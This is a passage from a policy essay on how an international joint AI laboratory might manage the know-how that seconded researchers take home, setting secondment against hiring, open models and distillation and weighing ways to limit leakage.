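| Running the cluster | Much of it, but specific to the equipment | Practical skill spread across a team | A similar cluster, or none if the programme rents one |

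A country with only a few hundred chips would therefore do best to send people to work on data and small experiments. A secondee who spent three years on the largest runs would have a rarer skill but might not be able to use it at home. Repeating DeepSeek-V3's training run on 256 chips would take 15 months.

Using that skill is also becoming more expensive. Abecassis and colleagues cite projections that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025. They put the computing power of all the G7 countries except the United States at the equivalent of 79,000 leading chips in October 2025, compared with more than a million for the United States. If most members of a joint laboratory cannot afford a frontier run of their own, they have less to fear from what each other's staff take home, at least about large-scale training. A member with an AI company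 rich enough to pay for such a run would be an exception.

### What changes when AI systems do the work

AI systems now write most of the code at frontier laboratories and lead part of their research. A researcher seconded in 2027 may therefore learn a different job from the one Mistral's founders did before they left Meta and DeepMind in 2023.

There is a good case that the use of AI agents in research is moving know-how out of people and into records and models. An agent has only its training, its instructions and the files it can open, so researchers have to write down background that a human colleague would have picked up in conversation. The agents' logs also record failed attempts that people would seldom have bothered to describe. Much of what Collins called relational knowledge becomes explicit without anyone setting out to document it. A laboratory can use the logs to train its next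 model, which may then be able to do some of what the laboratory's experienced engineers could.

Such a model could do for a home programme what the PCR machine did for molecular biology. In 2023 the programme might have needed a returnee to show it how to write efficient training software. Now it can pay for a model that writes much of that software, if the model's owner will sell access.

If more of the laboratory's know-how is in files, members should worry less about informal conversations and more about who can download what. A person takes years to absorb a laboratory's experience, but anyone with access can copy a set of logs or a trained model much faster. Juijn and colleagues would give models in the sensitive tier the same basic level of protection as the laboratory's algorithmic secrets.

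Secondees may also get less practice. An engineer who has watched agents repair training runs for three years could come home with a full account of the repairs but little ability to make them himself. Collins found a similar problem when people tried to learn to build a laser from someone who had never built one.

The opposite argument is that judgement becomes more valuable when the work around it gets easier. A team that could write the code for 60 experiments a week and had enough chips to run 50 could try nearly everything. If agents can now prepare 1,000 and the team still has chips for 50, it has to reject 19 out of every 20. Choosing badly wastes most of the laboratory's computing power. Researchers must also decide which of the agents' surprising results are real, a skill similar to the patience the Glasgow physicists learned from their Russian visitor.

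This second argument is probably right about the next few years, at least for decisions about large and expensive runs. Few people make such decisions, and each takes months to prove right or wrong, so there is little experience to record. But if AI systems already lead some research, they may soon make many of these choices too. A researcher seconded from 2027 to 2030 could spend three years learning a skill that the home programme can buy by the time he returns. Shorter stays would reduce this risk, and a visit may be enough for people who already have relevant skill, as the laser builders did.

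Abecassis and colleagues expect the best models to speed up further AI development and so widen the gap between countries that have them and those that do not. If that happens, members of a joint laboratory may argue more about who can use its best model than about who gets to send staff.

### Secondment compared with other routes

A home programme can get some of the same capability without lending anyone.

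| Route | What it provides | What it leaves out | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment | Experience, the reasons behind decisions, and contacts | The rest of the team and the equipment | The host, by refusing people or telling them little |
| Hiring | The same from someone who already has the skill, and sometimes from a whole team | The former employer's code and secrets | Nobody, if the employee is free to leave and the pay is high enough |
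| Open models | A working model at once | Much of how to build the next one | The developer, by keeping later models closed |
| Distillation | Some of a stronger model's abilities | A way to go beyond that model | The stronger model's owner, by restricting access |

Open models limit how much time a secondment can save. Abecassis and colleagues say in one place that open models are more than six months behind closed ones, and in another that the lag is only about three months for some capabilities. If an open model will offer a capability in six months anyway, a returnee can bring it home at most six months early, which is a small gain from a three-year secondment.

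Downloading a model is less useful to a country that wants to be able to build its own, because the country gets the result of thousands of decisions without learning how the developers made them. The most powerful models may also become unavailable, since Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press for limits on their release. Distillation has the same weakness, because it depends on someone else's model. If access ended, a country that had relied on either method would have few people who knew how to continue the work.

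Hiring is the closest substitute for secondment, and often the better one. Juijn and colleagues allow €500,000 a year for each member of staff, so fifty experienced people would cost €75 million over three years. They could start teaching at once, whereas secondees spend those years away. But people who move for a high salary may move again for a higher one, and a small country may not find fifty people willing to come.

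### Ways to limit what staff take home

The simplest way for a joint laboratory to prevent secondees from taking know-how home would be to employ its researchers permanently instead of seconding them, with no posts waiting for them elsewhere. This would keep experienced teams together, and no member would have first claim on their skills. Petropoulos and colleagues want the laboratory to hire freely, without nationality rules. They point to EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, which had such rules and other restrictions and had only 36 staff by 2023. EuroHPC itself blamed a shortage of specialists and of administrators to recruit them.

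If a joint laboratory employs permanent staff instead of secondees, its members lose the knowledge transfer that Hoos and Irgens consider one of CERN's great strengths. MCC hired mostly from outside its members, and they made little use of its results. Permanent staff can also resign. If a leading AI company in one member country offers them enough, it will get the know-how anyway, while members without such companies get nothing.

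Separating teams would give secondees access to only some of the work. Petropoulos and colleagues propose keeping most sensitive projects in secure in-house teams and running many of the others through a network of universities and companies. This could work well for a project that needs little from other projects, such as a tool for cyber defence. It would work less well for training a large model, because data, design and hardware affect one another, and an engineer who cannot see the data may waste days looking for a fault in the chips.

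Their plan also includes "systems engineers", who would follow work across the whole laboratory and connect it with outside users. They would reduce the harm done by separation, but each would know more of the laboratory's work than almost anyone else, so members would probably have to accept permanent staff in these roles. Stricter separation would let members use the finished model without seeing how the laboratory made it, as Urenco does with its centrifuges, but then there would be little point in sending researchers.

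A waiting period would stop staff from doing similar work for some months after they left. Because AI know-how ages quickly, even a year's wait might remove much of its value to a rival. But if all 3,000 staff in Juijn and colleagues' proposal came on three-year secondments, about 1,000 would go home each year. Paying each to wait a year would cost €500 million annually, adding a third to the wage bill. The researchers would also lose practice, and some of the best would refuse to come.

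Waiting periods would be even harder to enforce. A company that hires someone before the period ends may face a lawsuit, but a government can question its own returning citizens in private, and its partners may never find out. Waiting periods therefore suit company employees better than staff seconded by a government, unless the governments involved already trust each other enough not to need such a rule.

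Equal quotas would be hard for small countries to fill, though they appeal to governments because they look fair. If EFAI's seven founding countries shared 3,000 places equally, each would have to find about 430 people. Luxembourg could not do that without recruiting abroad, and the laboratory would have to turn away good German and French candidates. Equal numbers would not produce equal gains either, because a member with more chips and a strong company can do far more with the same number of returnees. Linking places to payments, as SEMATECH did, would be harder to defend among states, because the poorest members would learn the least.

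The laboratory could also publish everything, so that no member gains an advantage from its papers, code or models. The Taipei Times (2025) carried a proposal for an "Airbus for AI", an international laboratory that would train basic models and give them away. EFAI has also committed to open science. Publication works best if it includes failed experiments and training logs, which contain much of what returning researchers would otherwise know and outsiders would not. Writing these up properly takes time that researchers would rather spend on new work, although AI systems can probably do some of the writing.

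Full publication helps countries that paid nothing as much as it helps members, which gives a finance minister a reason to wait for the results rather than join. Members' main advantage over outsiders is then the unwritten know-how that staff take home. Some might consider that a fair return on members' money. Safety is a more serious problem, because anyone can misuse a published model. Petropoulos and colleagues would publish models at first, license more dangerous ones to approved companies, and let customers use the most dangerous only through the laboratory's own service. Publication would therefore stop when members had most reason to fear what returning staff know.

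The last remedy is to limit joint work to safety. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) considers whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. It finds that ways to verify what others are doing with AI and shared protocols may be suitable areas. A country may want its rival's researchers to go home and use what they have learned in these areas, because it is safer itself when the rival's systems are safe. Grieco's worry that a partner will gain more then has much less force.

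Members would give up most of the economic benefits that EFAI's founders hope for. Safety research is also hard to separate from the rest. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model, needs large models and a lot of computing power. Juijn and colleagues suggest it for the laboratory's open tier, but a researcher who learns why a model fails may also learn how to make it more capable. Verification is a better subject for rivals because they need a method they all trust. A returnee who helped develop it can explain it to a sceptical government at home.
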